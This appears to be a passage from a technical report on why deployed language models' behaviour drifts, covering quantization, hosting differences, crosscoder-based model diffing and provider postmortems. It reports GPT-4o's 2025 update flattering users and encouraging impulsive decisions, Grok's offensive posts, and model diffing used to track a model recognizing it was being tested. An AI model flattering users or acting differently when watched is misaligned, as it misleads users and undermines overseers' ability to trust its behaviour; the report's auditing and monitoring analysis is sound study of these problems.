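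Training is much more sensitive to the mismatch, because each update builds on the errors of the last. The *Diagnosing* paper describes a serving engine whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. In one experiment, a model trained with vLLM improved at first, but then its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact engine, the score rose to 0.534. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it has no such feedback loop, and a mismatch that ruins a training run can be harmless to users.

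Some apparent mismatches come from sampling settings or retokenization rather than rounding. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that top-p sampling can make the probabilities a server reports differ from the ones it sampled from. Converting text back into tokens can also produce a different sequence from the one the model generated. Anyone comparing two servers has to rule out these differences first.

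### One model at several hosting companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can sell access to the model. Each host chooses its own software, precision and settings, though customers may expect the same product everywhere.

Moonshot AI, the company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a test for other companies that host it. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own API. It checks whether the hosted model calls a tool when the official version does, and whether the calls have the right format.

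The table combines results from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* and Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Turbo is another version that Moonshot itself offers.

| Model | Host | Tool calls | In valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot Turbo | 1,301 | 1,301 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1,958 | 1,958 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 |
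| Kimi K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 |

Moonshot's own two versions differ by just over 1% in each test, which chance could easily explain. Fireworks made 255 fewer tool calls than Moonshot, or 13% fewer, and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 120 between counts of this size. All of Fireworks's calls were valid, so checking only their format would have missed the difference. But fewer calls aren't necessarily worse, since a model may call tools it doesn't need.

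The differences can be much larger. The vLLM post describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results by running the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM. Its author called the first results "broken".

Hosts can differ from the official version for several reasons:

- Quantization. Moonshot's later verifier, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes, includes a maths test with long answers because short benchmarks can hide the damage from lower precision, as well as faults in the key-value cache.
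- Chat templates. A template turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking. If it leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.
- Tool-call parsing. If the server's parser expects a slightly different format, a perfectly good call may reach the developer as ordinary text.
- Default settings. In Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company tells people who run other benchmarks to use its recommended configuration. Its own tool-call test of this model used temperature 1 and allowed 64,000 tokens. A host with a much lower limit would cut off long answers.

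Only quantization can change the model's weights. The other three affect its input, the choice of tokens or the handling of its output.

Moonshot works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix problems in that software, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before release. It also competes with those hosts, and the verifier scores them against Moonshot's own API as the correct answer. A low score therefore shows that a host's output differs from Moonshot's, but it takes further tests to tell whether the host's answers are worse.

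### What quantization changes

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Suppose the weights in one small group range from −0.8 to 0.7. A simple method would store them in steps of 0.1, so 0.234 becomes 0.2 and 0.268 becomes 0.3. Other groups can use larger or smaller steps.

In the formula Sample(Run(weights, Assemble(message))), quantizing the weights replaces them with a rounded copy without retraining the model. Quantizing only the activations or the key-value cache changes Run instead.

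In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether changes in numerical precision leave traces in a model's text. They asked 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of several open-weight models 3,000 general questions. They then ran the answers through the 16-bit model and trained a simple classifier on its activations to identify which version had written each answer. The classifier was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For Gemma 3 27B, it recognized 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones.

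Quantization clearly changed the models' activations, even where their text showed almost no sign of it. When all three versions received the same prompt, a classifier could identify the version from its activations with nearly 100% accuracy right after the first quantized layer.

Izawa and colleagues also trained the 16-bit model to recognize quantized text. It picked out the 4-bit version more than 85% of the time when given answers from all three versions side by side, but identified the version with only about 38% accuracy when given a single answer. A user with one disappointing reply is in a similar position, and asking the model doesn't help, because the models could not reliably report whether they were quantized.

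Text that looks the same can still be less accurate, so this experiment doesn't measure how much ability a model loses. Some 4-bit models gave unusual answers about their own condition, and Izawa and colleagues thought the likely reason was a severe loss of performance. The answers also varied widely with the quantization method, so knowing only that a model is 4-bit is little help in predicting how well it will work.

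Using 8-bit precision had a large effect when Li and colleagues trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles. The model solved 26.4% of the test puzzles after training on answers from a copy with 8-bit weights, activations and cache, compared with 46.5% when a 16-bit copy wrote the answers. A mathematical correction for the 8-bit copy's altered probabilities brought the score back to 46.5%, so the copy was good enough to learn from, but only with that correction.

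Safety behaviour needs its own tests, because general questions like those in the study by Izawa and colleagues would hardly show a change in refusals. A model may be almost equally likely to refuse a request or answer it, and a small shift in the logits could change the outcome. The direct test is to send the same harmful and harmless requests to the original and quantized versions many times and count how often each refuses.

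### Where the ordinary range ends

It is normal for wording to differ at temperature 0, as the Feynman experiment shows, and for two nearly tied tokens to swap places. It is not normal for a token that was far ahead to lose its lead, at least in a dense model. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and the next has 6%. To swap them, the difference between their logits has to change by more than ln(90/6), or about 2.7. In the dense model that Yu and colleagues tested, the largest shifts in opposite directions were 1.00 and 0.91, which total only 1.91. The Claude fault of August 2025, by contrast, could remove the most probable token outright.

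With a mixture-of-experts model, a large shift in a single token is weak evidence of a fault. About one token in 1,000 shifted by more than 2, and the largest shift among 12 million tokens was 19. A rate of one in 100 would be ten times the measured rate and a good reason to look for a fault.

When comparing test scores between servers, the size of the test matters as much as the size of the drop. A two-point difference on a small maths test is ordinary, but Gemma 3's loss of nearly 30% on HellaSwag was far outside normal variation.

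These limits are only a rough guide to ChatGPT or Claude, because most of the measurements compare two different programs running fairly small open-weight models. Two copies of the same program on the same kind of chip should differ less, while a model that runs on several kinds of chip may differ more.

Variation caused by traffic should mostly average out over many requests, as it did for GPT-4.1's logprobs, and statistical tests for silent changes rely on this. A lasting shift in the average is a sign that something has changed, but not necessarily for the worse. Li and colleagues found that the numerical gap between two engines stays roughly constant during training, so a provider that moves to new serving software may permanently shift its model's probabilities without making the answers less accurate.

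## Which of these failures can internal model diffing see?

When a served model's behaviour shifts by more than rounding can explain, its developer can look for the change inside the model. Internal model diffing compares the weights or activations of two versions, as a programmer's "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two files. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. If it works, auditors could review a new model by studying only what has changed since the last one.

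A behavioural test finds only what its designers thought to test for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) say the main advantage of diffing is that it doesn't require deciding in advance what to look for. They also note that Anthropic used diffing for the safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how signs that the model recognized when it was being tested emerged during training.

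### Subtracting the weights

A weight comparison subtracts each weight in one version of a model from the matching weight in another version with the same architecture. If every difference is zero, the two weight files define the same model. An engineer who only needs to know whether the files are identical can compare their hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash.

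Comparing two models' weights shows exactly whether they differ, but any difference is hard to interpret. A large model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them has a meaning a person could name. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models' weights stay remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions, even though fine-tuning can turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. Quantization can alter nearly every weight and leave the answers much as they were.

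### Comparing activations

An activation comparison runs both models on the same text and records their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces at each token. Each list has 960 entries in SmolLM2-360M, the small model used in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), and several thousand in larger models. The researcher subtracts one model's list from the other's at the same layer and token.

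Single activations are about as hard to interpret as single weights, because models represent more concepts than there are numbers in each list of activations. They represent these concepts as directions, which are patterns across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such directions, called features, and describes each list of activations as the sum of a few of them. One feature might be active when a model refuses a request, and another when the text is about cooking.

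The simplest way to compare two models with a sparse autoencoder is to train it only on the differences between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* calls this a Diff-SAE. The alternative is to train one network on both models' activations, so that it learns which features they share.

### The crosscoder: one dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues introduced this second approach, the crosscoder. Suppose models A and B read the same text and produce activations h_A and h_B. The crosscoder first computes how active each feature is:

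f = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + e)

E_A, E_B and e are numbers that the crosscoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each feature i has a single strength f_i on a given text but two decoder vectors, a_i for model A and b_i for model B. The crosscoder uses them to rebuild both sets of activations:

ĥ_A = Σ_i f_i a_i + c_A  and  ĥ_B = Σ_i f_i b_i + c_B

The constants c_A and c_B are also learned. Training then minimizes this loss:

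L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations. The third is an L1 penalty on every active feature, proportional to the feature's strength and to the norm (length) of its decoder vectors. A larger λ leads to fewer active features, which are usually easier to interpret.

If a feature helps to rebuild only model B, its vector for model A should shrink to nothing. Researchers check this with the relative decoder norm:

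R_i = ‖b_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

A feature with a norm of 1.0 in both models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with a norm of 0 in model A and 1.2 in model B scores 1 and counts as specific to model B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. The base-only and fine-tuned-only groups each had between four and five thousand features, less than half a percent of the total. Most of these were not immediately interpretable, and the researchers describe their published examples as cherry-picked. A few thousand shared features pointed in nearly unrelated or opposed directions in the two models. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

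### Features that only look new

The three clear groups were partly a product of the loss function. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model and described two ways a shared concept can be mistaken for a new one.

One of them is called Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activations on some text and 0.4 units to the base model's. If a feature reconstructs u of c units, the loss is (c − u)² for the error plus λu for the penalty. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at u = c − 0.5, or at zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 2.5 units for the chat model and none for the base model. The feature gets a relative norm of 1 and looks like a product of fine-tuning, although the base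 model already had the concept.

The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns a shared feature as two separate features, one per model. The penalty is f(‖a‖ + ‖b‖) for one shared feature and f‖a‖ + f‖b‖ for two separate features with the same strength. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one marked "base only" and one "chat only", that pointed in exactly the same direction.

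To catch both errors, they calculated how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 "chat only" features from the standard crosscoder failed this check to some degree.

The recommended remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty on size with a fixed limit on how many features can be active across a batch of texts. Nothing then pushes a weak decoder vector to zero, and a duplicated concept takes up one of the limited places. The crosscoder trained this way marked fewer features as specific to the chat model, but more of them were genuine. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

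Crosscoders are also slow to learn features exclusive to one model, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once and training therefore favours it. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to be active on many texts and to mix unrelated meanings. One response is to designate some features as shared and penalize them less, so that they absorb what the models have in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) gives a penalty of about 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual rate for these features.

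Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A cannot be used to reconstruct B's activations. In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, this version found several features for pro-Chinese-government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A standard crosscoder found only one, broader feature of this kind, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

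They also tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than reporting a spurious one. It is less worthwhile for an engineer investigating a regression, because a false alarm may lead them to spend a week on a model that has nothing wrong with it.

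### Why equal weights give a difference of zero

In the shorthand answer = Sample(Run(weights, Assemble(message))), activations are the intermediate results of Run. They depend on the weights w, on the context c that Assemble produces, and on the machine m, meaning the hardware, kernels and batch that carry out the calculation. The difference between two recordings is:

D = A(w₂, c₂, m₂) − A(w₁, c₁, m₁)

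A researcher who compares two models gives both the same text and runs both in the same software, so c₁ = c₂ and m₁ = m₂. This isolates the effect of the weights. If the weights are also equal, the two terms are the same calculation, and D is zero at every layer and token. Running more texts or training a better crosscoder can't change that. Any difference the researcher reports comes from the method or from a condition that didn't hold, for instance because the two runs used different batch sizes.

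The tools differ in how reliably they return this zero. A Diff-SAE receives only zeros for every text, so each of its features has the same value on every text and picks out nothing. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty may still split shared concepts into two "exclusive" halves, since the penalty is the same either way. The divided dictionary would very likely report differences between a model and its own copy, because training uses the features reserved for each model to reduce that model's error, and if the model has no concepts of its own, those features will fill up with shared ones. An engineer can find out how many false differences to expect by first running the tool on two copies of the same model.

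### Recording what users actually received

To get a difference from equal weights, someone has to give up one of the other two conditions.

Changing the context is the easier option. The engineer runs the same weights with the old system prompt and then with the new one, and compares the activations at the user's message and at a fixed answer. The words there are identical in both runs, but the activations differ because attention carries information forward from the system prompt. A longer prompt also moves every later word to a new position. To separate this shift from the effect of the instruction's meaning, the engineer can add neutral text as long as the new instruction to the old prompt.

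The recording has to use the context the model actually received. Claude Code lost its reasoning because a setting made Anthropic's API clear it from the context. An engineer who copied the messages but left out that setting would have restored the missing reasoning and found no difference.

Model diffing has more trouble detecting faults in the serving system. If a kernel on a production server returns wrong numbers, a research copy of the model still gives correct activations, because it doesn't run that kernel in the same way. The engineer has to record activations on the affected server, at the batch sizes that trigger the fault, and compare them with activations from a healthy server. Rounding makes activations differ slightly even between two healthy servers, and much more in a mixture-of-experts model, so the fault's effect has to be distinguishable from this normal variation.

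Recording everything would also take a lot of storage. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, each stored in 16 bits, produces about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A provider would have to record only a small sample of requests or only a few layers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions recording activations in its explanation of its serving faults.

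Some faults lie outside Run, and even activations recorded on the affected server look normal at the step where such a fault occurs. Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of France is" and a faulty sampler drops "Paris" and picks "located" instead. The activations up to that point are the same as on a healthy server. They differ at the next step only because the texts now differ. If an engineer gives a healthy server the text "The capital of France is located", it produces the same activations as the faulty one, apart from rounding, so the activations can't show that the sampler caused the wrong token.

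Model diffing can miss a routing error if the engineer compares the wrong two systems. Comparing last week's Claude Sonnet 4 with this week's shows no difference if the model hasn't changed, even if some requests are going to servers that are configured differently. To find the fault, the engineer has to suspect that requests are reaching the wrong type of server, then compare the two types.

### The incidents compared

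The next table applies this reasoning to each incident. The "no" entries are based on the providers' own accounts, because no outsider has compared the weights.

| Incident | Did the weights differ? | Would activations differ? | What someone would have to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024: nonsense | Not stated | Unknown | Activations on the affected GPU configurations |
| Grok, February 2025: instruction about sources | No | Yes | The same questions with and without the line |
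| GPT-4o, April 2025: sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Ordinary conversations, in research software |
| Grok, May 2025: "white genocide" | No | Yes | The altered prompt, which xAI never published |
| Grok, July 2025: praise for Hitler | No, but disputed | Yes | The appended instructions and the X threads |
| Grok 4, July 2025: searches for Musk's views | Yes, compared with Grok 3 | Yes | Questions that trigger the searches |
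| GPT-5, August 2025: broken router | Yes, between variants | Yes | Which variant answered each prompt |
| Claude, August 2025: misrouted requests | Unknown | Probably | Activations on both types of server |
| Claude, August 2025: rare tokens | No | Unknown | Activations on the affected TPU servers |
| Claude, August 2025: lost top token | No | Only after the wrong token | Each server's own output |
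| Codex, autumn 2025: switches of language | No | Only after the wrong token | Each session's own output |
| Claude Code, March 2026: medium effort | No | Yes, at the latest once the reasoning differs | Requests with their effort setting |
| Claude Code, March 2026: lost reasoning | No | Yes | The context after the API removed reasoning |
| Claude Code, April 2026: length limit | No | Yes | The full system prompt |

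Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made clear whether the faults behind ChatGPT's nonsense and Claude's rare tokens came before or after the logits, so it is unknown whether internal model diffing could have seen them. A recording of activations on the affected machines would have caught a fault in the forward pass. If the fault came after the logits, the activations would have looked normal until the first wrong token.

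For the misrouted Claude requests, the right method depends on how the long-context servers differed from the ordinary ones, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Comparing their weights would have revealed any extra training, but only a recording made on the servers would have shown the effect of a compressed cache.

The length limit in Claude Code could easily have misled a researcher, because it arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. A comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 would have found many real differences in the weights, none of them related to the limit, which Anthropic later removed. To isolate the limit's effect, the researcher would have had to run one model with and without it. The GPT-5 router presents a similar problem. A crosscoder can compare models of different sizes, but the differences between a small variant and a large one don't reveal that a prompt went to the wrong variant.

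### Is diffing blind to prompts by design?

The derivation covers the standard diffing experiment, in which two models read the same text, so that only differences in their weights can show up. Several research groups also compare activations with the weights held fixed, to study what a prompt does.

These groups look for directions that correspond to a character trait or role. Such directions are often called persona vectors, after a 2025 method. Jiralerspong and Bricken used that method to find directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in Llama. They then used their crosscoder to translate the sycophantic direction into Qwen's activations. Adding it there made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

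Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, applied the idea to system prompts. They had two small open-weight models answer the same questions under prompts that assigned one of six occupations and under the default prompt. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under the occupation prompt. In the notation above, they kept w and m the same and changed only c.

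The researchers extracted each role's direction 30 times, and every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's average. This held even for a corporate mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, whose answers often overlap. It also held on questions outside the role's field, where the answers rarely expressed the role fully. An activation comparison might therefore detect a changed prompt that a reader of the answers would miss. But the researchers used only answers in which a judge model had found at least a fair amount of the role, so the study doesn't show that comparing activations can detect a prompt that leaves no trace in the text.

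A reliable direction also doesn't capture everything a prompt does. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues removed the role prompt and added the direction to the activations instead, the share of answers clearly in the role rose by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen but by no more than 7 in Llama. In Llama, the written prompt did about 20 points better than the direction. A provider could use such a direction to detect a change to its prompt, but not to predict how much the change would affect users.

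*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and asked three open-weight models 240 questions under these prompts. They averaged each model's activations for every character. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's normal role as a helpful assistant, and the researchers could place any conversation on this scale.

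Even with the weights and system prompt fixed, a conversation could move a model along the assistant axis. Coding and other practical requests kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and questions about the models' nature moved them away from it, and that movement predicted harmful or bizarre answers.

A provider could measure a sample of its live traffic on the same scale. If Grok's activations had moved far from the assistant end shortly after 11 PM on July 7, 2025, xAI might have had a warning before users posted the results. This is speculation, since nobody has published such measurements for Grok. An instruction to answer like a person might also move a model's activations a long way without doing harm.

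Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma 2, which had no assistant training. The range of characters therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, and a prompt selects among them. If Grok works the same way, this supports the view that its model and instructions together caused the July posts.

A third kind of comparison uses the served model's answers instead of its activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives two sets of answers to a separate "reader" model and counts how often each of the reader's features is active in each set. In one test, the answers came from a single model, with the same weights throughout, prompted to write in different tones. The features with the largest differences matched the known tones.

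The reader works from finished text, so this method can pick up the effects of a prompt, a kernel or a sampler but can't tell them apart. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives the reader both the question and the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means one thing after "Should I help my friend?" and another after "Should I hurt my friend?" The paper also finds that simpler methods based on language models do about as well. *Interpretable Embeddings* reports the opposite for its own two baselines, so the value of the reader's features is still in dispute.

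When a provider suspects a change in its prompt's wording, an even easier test is to compare the old and new text directly. Activations become useful afterwards, when the provider knows which lines changed but not what effect they have, as with the harmless-looking lines in xAI's appended text.

### What a null result could have settled about Grok

A model diff that finds no difference is useful when people suspect the weights. In July 2025, xAI said the faulty update was independent of Grok's language model. Wccftech printed the statement, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summarized it as blaming the system prompt rather than the model. Neither outlet could check the claim, but comparing the weights from both dates in dispute could have tested it.

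| Versions of @grok's weights | If they are equal | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| July 3 and July 6 | The improvement that Musk announced on July 4 was not in the weights | New weights may have made the bot more fragile before the old instructions returned |
| July 7 before 11 PM and July 8 | The update left the model alone, as xAI said | xAI's account is wrong or incomplete |

Equal weights in both rows would have disproved the suspicion that xAI had quietly fine-tuned the bot or switched it to an early Grok 4, but the model could still have contributed to the outcome.

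xAI could have run this check in minutes and published the hashes. Outsiders would still have had to trust that the hashes belonged to the weights on the servers, so an auditor with access to those servers would have been more convincing. The auditor would also have to allow for copies in different formats, because a quantized copy has a different hash although nobody has retrained the model.

A crosscoder is the wrong tool for this purpose. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders lack the sensitivity to recover subtle changes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. A crosscoder that finds nothing may have missed a small change, while subtracting the weights reveals any change. Crosscoders are useful once the weights are known to differ and someone needs to find out what the difference means.

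### GPT-4o, where the weights had changed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update came from new post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a pretrained model with example answers and rewards. Comparing the weights of the old and new versions would have shown every weight that training had changed.

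OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Researchers developed diffing for this situation, in which two versions of one model differ by a change that nobody had planned. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour before release. The claim is hypothetical because they didn't have the two versions, and nobody has published such a test.

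Model diffing may not have caught the sycophancy easily. The earlier GPT-4o presumably had some representation of flattery too, so the update probably strengthened an existing tendency rather than adding a new one. If a feature's decoder vector is 20% longer in the new model, its relative norm is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. A crosscoder would class it as shared, and an auditor who looked only at exclusive features would miss it. An auditor could instead measure how far the activations had moved along a known sycophancy direction, but would first have to suspect sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not test for it at the time, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

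Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other results were good. Diffing might still have helped those testers, because even a noisy list of the features that had changed most could have given them something specific to investigate.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory, which adds information from a user's earlier conversations to the input, sometimes made the sycophancy worse. A comparison on short test questions without memory would have missed that part of the effect.

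OpenAI's first repair also changed the context. The company completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. For part of that time, ChatGPT ran the new weights with the corrected prompt. Comparing the new weights with the old ones would have given the same result on Monday morning as on Saturday, although users were already getting better answers.

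## Why did the providers' own tests miss these faults, and how is a cause traced?

Model diffing could not have found most of these faults, so the providers depended on benchmarks, their staff's use of the products, and user complaints. In both Claude incidents, users complained before Anthropic's tests pointed to a problem.

### What got past the tests in 2025

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests before it changes the servers that run Claude. Engineers also make spot checks, and small "canary" groups get each change before everyone else. All of these checks missed the three bugs of August 2025, and Anthropic explained why in its postmortem.

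Evaluation scores rose and fell by chance, so a small drop didn't stand out. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a faulty sampler puts a wrong number into a calculation, the model may correct it a line later. A benchmark that grades only the final answer then records a pass, even though a user would see a muddled explanation.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

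The company also had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day a load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Nobody connected the two immediately, because the change looked routine.

Testing the model before release could not have caught the routing bug, because the model would have passed a benchmark run on an ordinary server. Only tests sent through the live router could have reached the long-context servers, and at first the router sent fewer than one in a hundred requests there.

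### What got past them in 2026

Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff all missed the clearing bug in Claude Code. Anthropic says the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and few tests wait that long. Even a test that simulated the idle period could have missed the bug if it stopped before the third message.

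Many employees were also using builds meant for testing new features instead of the public version. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and involved server-side message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested public builds. If the display change also suppressed the bug for customers, it affected fewer people than the dates it was live suggest, but Anthropic gave no figures.

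The length limit in the system prompt got through because the original evaluation set was too narrow to show the 3% drop.

Anthropic knew that results were slightly worse at medium reasoning effort and accepted this when it lowered the default, although InfoQ writes that internal testing failed to catch any of the three problems. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, which a benchmark can't measure.

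### How many trials it takes to see a small drop

Suppose a model passes a share p₁ of its test tasks before a change and p₂ after it. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance, two-sided). The number of independent trials needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

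The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell a pass rate of 70% from one of 67%, the engineer needs 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 trials per version. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a drop half as large needs about four times as many trials.

Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. The next table assumes that a fault lowers scores by 20 points on the requests it affects. The shares of 0.8% and 16% are Anthropic's figures for misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, but the 20 points are invented, because the company never said how much worse those answers were.

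| What the engineer compares | Pass rates | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% of them faulty | 70% and 69.84% | 1.3 million |
| All requests, 16% of them faulty | 70% and 66.8% | 3,300 |
| Healthy servers and faulty servers | 70% and 50% | 90 |

A fault can therefore disrupt a user's work for a whole afternoon yet barely show in the average. The last row shows that an engineer who already suspects which servers to compare can find the same fault with only about 90 trials per group.

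Testing both versions on the same tasks makes a drop easier to detect, because a hard task is usually hard for both. If 6% of tasks are passed only by the old version and 3% only by the new one, about 780 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point drop. Repeating a few tasks many times is less useful than adding different ones. Fifty tasks run 75 times each give 3,750 trials but cover only fifty situations, so they may miss a fault that appears only when, for example, a user leaves a session idle over lunch.

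### Looking for the symptom

Testing for a specific symptom, as Anthropic does for unexpected characters, can find a rare fault with far less effort than measuring a pass rate.

Suppose a healthy system puts such a character into one answer in 100,000 and a faulty one into one in 1,000. A scan of 10,000 answers would then find an average of 0.1 cases if the system is healthy and 10 if it is faulty. An alarm set to go off at three cases would catch the fault 99.7% of the time and almost never go off by mistake. Even if every affected answer also failed its task, the pass rate would fall only from 70% to 69.93%, and detecting that would take nearly 7 million trials per version.

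The symptom is informative because it rarely occurs in a healthy system, whereas wrong answers are so common that a few extra ones are hard to notice.

Similar checks would suit other faults in this report. At temperature 0, a server should always pick the token with the highest logit, so apart from ties, a single exception proves there is an error. The clearing bug made requests miss the cache, so a sudden fall in cached tokens after long breaks could have exposed it without anyone grading an answer. However, these checks only catch symptoms that someone has thought of in advance. Anthropic, for example, added its character test only after users had seen the characters.

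### What complaints are worth

Users reported problems in early August 2025 and again by early March 2026. Anthropic at first found both sets of reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. After the second postmortem, Willison (2026) wrote that the many complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

Users also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks and a programmer gives it ten a day. On about 4.7% of days, it will complete four or fewer. Among 100,000 such programmers, about 4,700 would see results that bad on any given day, and some of them would reasonably conclude that the product had gotten worse.

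A typical complaint is also hard to act on. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user opens with "Maybe it's me" and says Codex has got progressively worse. The user reports that it took five minutes to give vague answers to questions that rival products answered well in under 30 seconds. The user may be right, but the post includes no software version, time or prompt that an engineer could use to trace the cause.

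Providers that rely only on complaints can miss faults too, because they will hear mostly from people who watch the model work. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that quality drops are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later.

Complaints are much better evidence when the company can link them to a configuration. If a cluster of servers handles 10% of traffic, about 10 of every 100 complaints should come from it, with a standard deviation of 3. If 25 do, chance is an unlikely explanation. Engineers can then investigate that cluster first, though the excess may arise because it serves different customers or harder tasks.

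Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples had enabled it to find and fix the faults of 2026. Its earlier public answers were less complete. In mid-April, Fortune reported that Cherny was answering complaints by pointing to the medium effort default, which was only one of the causes the company eventually listed. After the postmortem, one user quoted by Fortune (2026) appreciated the explanation but did not trust that Anthropic had resolved everything.

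### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints in October 2025. Complaints had increased around September 15, when the company launched its GPT-5-Codex model. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem, but OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to work full time on finding one.

The company moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn pieces of code on or off for some users, and began removing 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two customers could easily have been using different versions of the product without knowing it.

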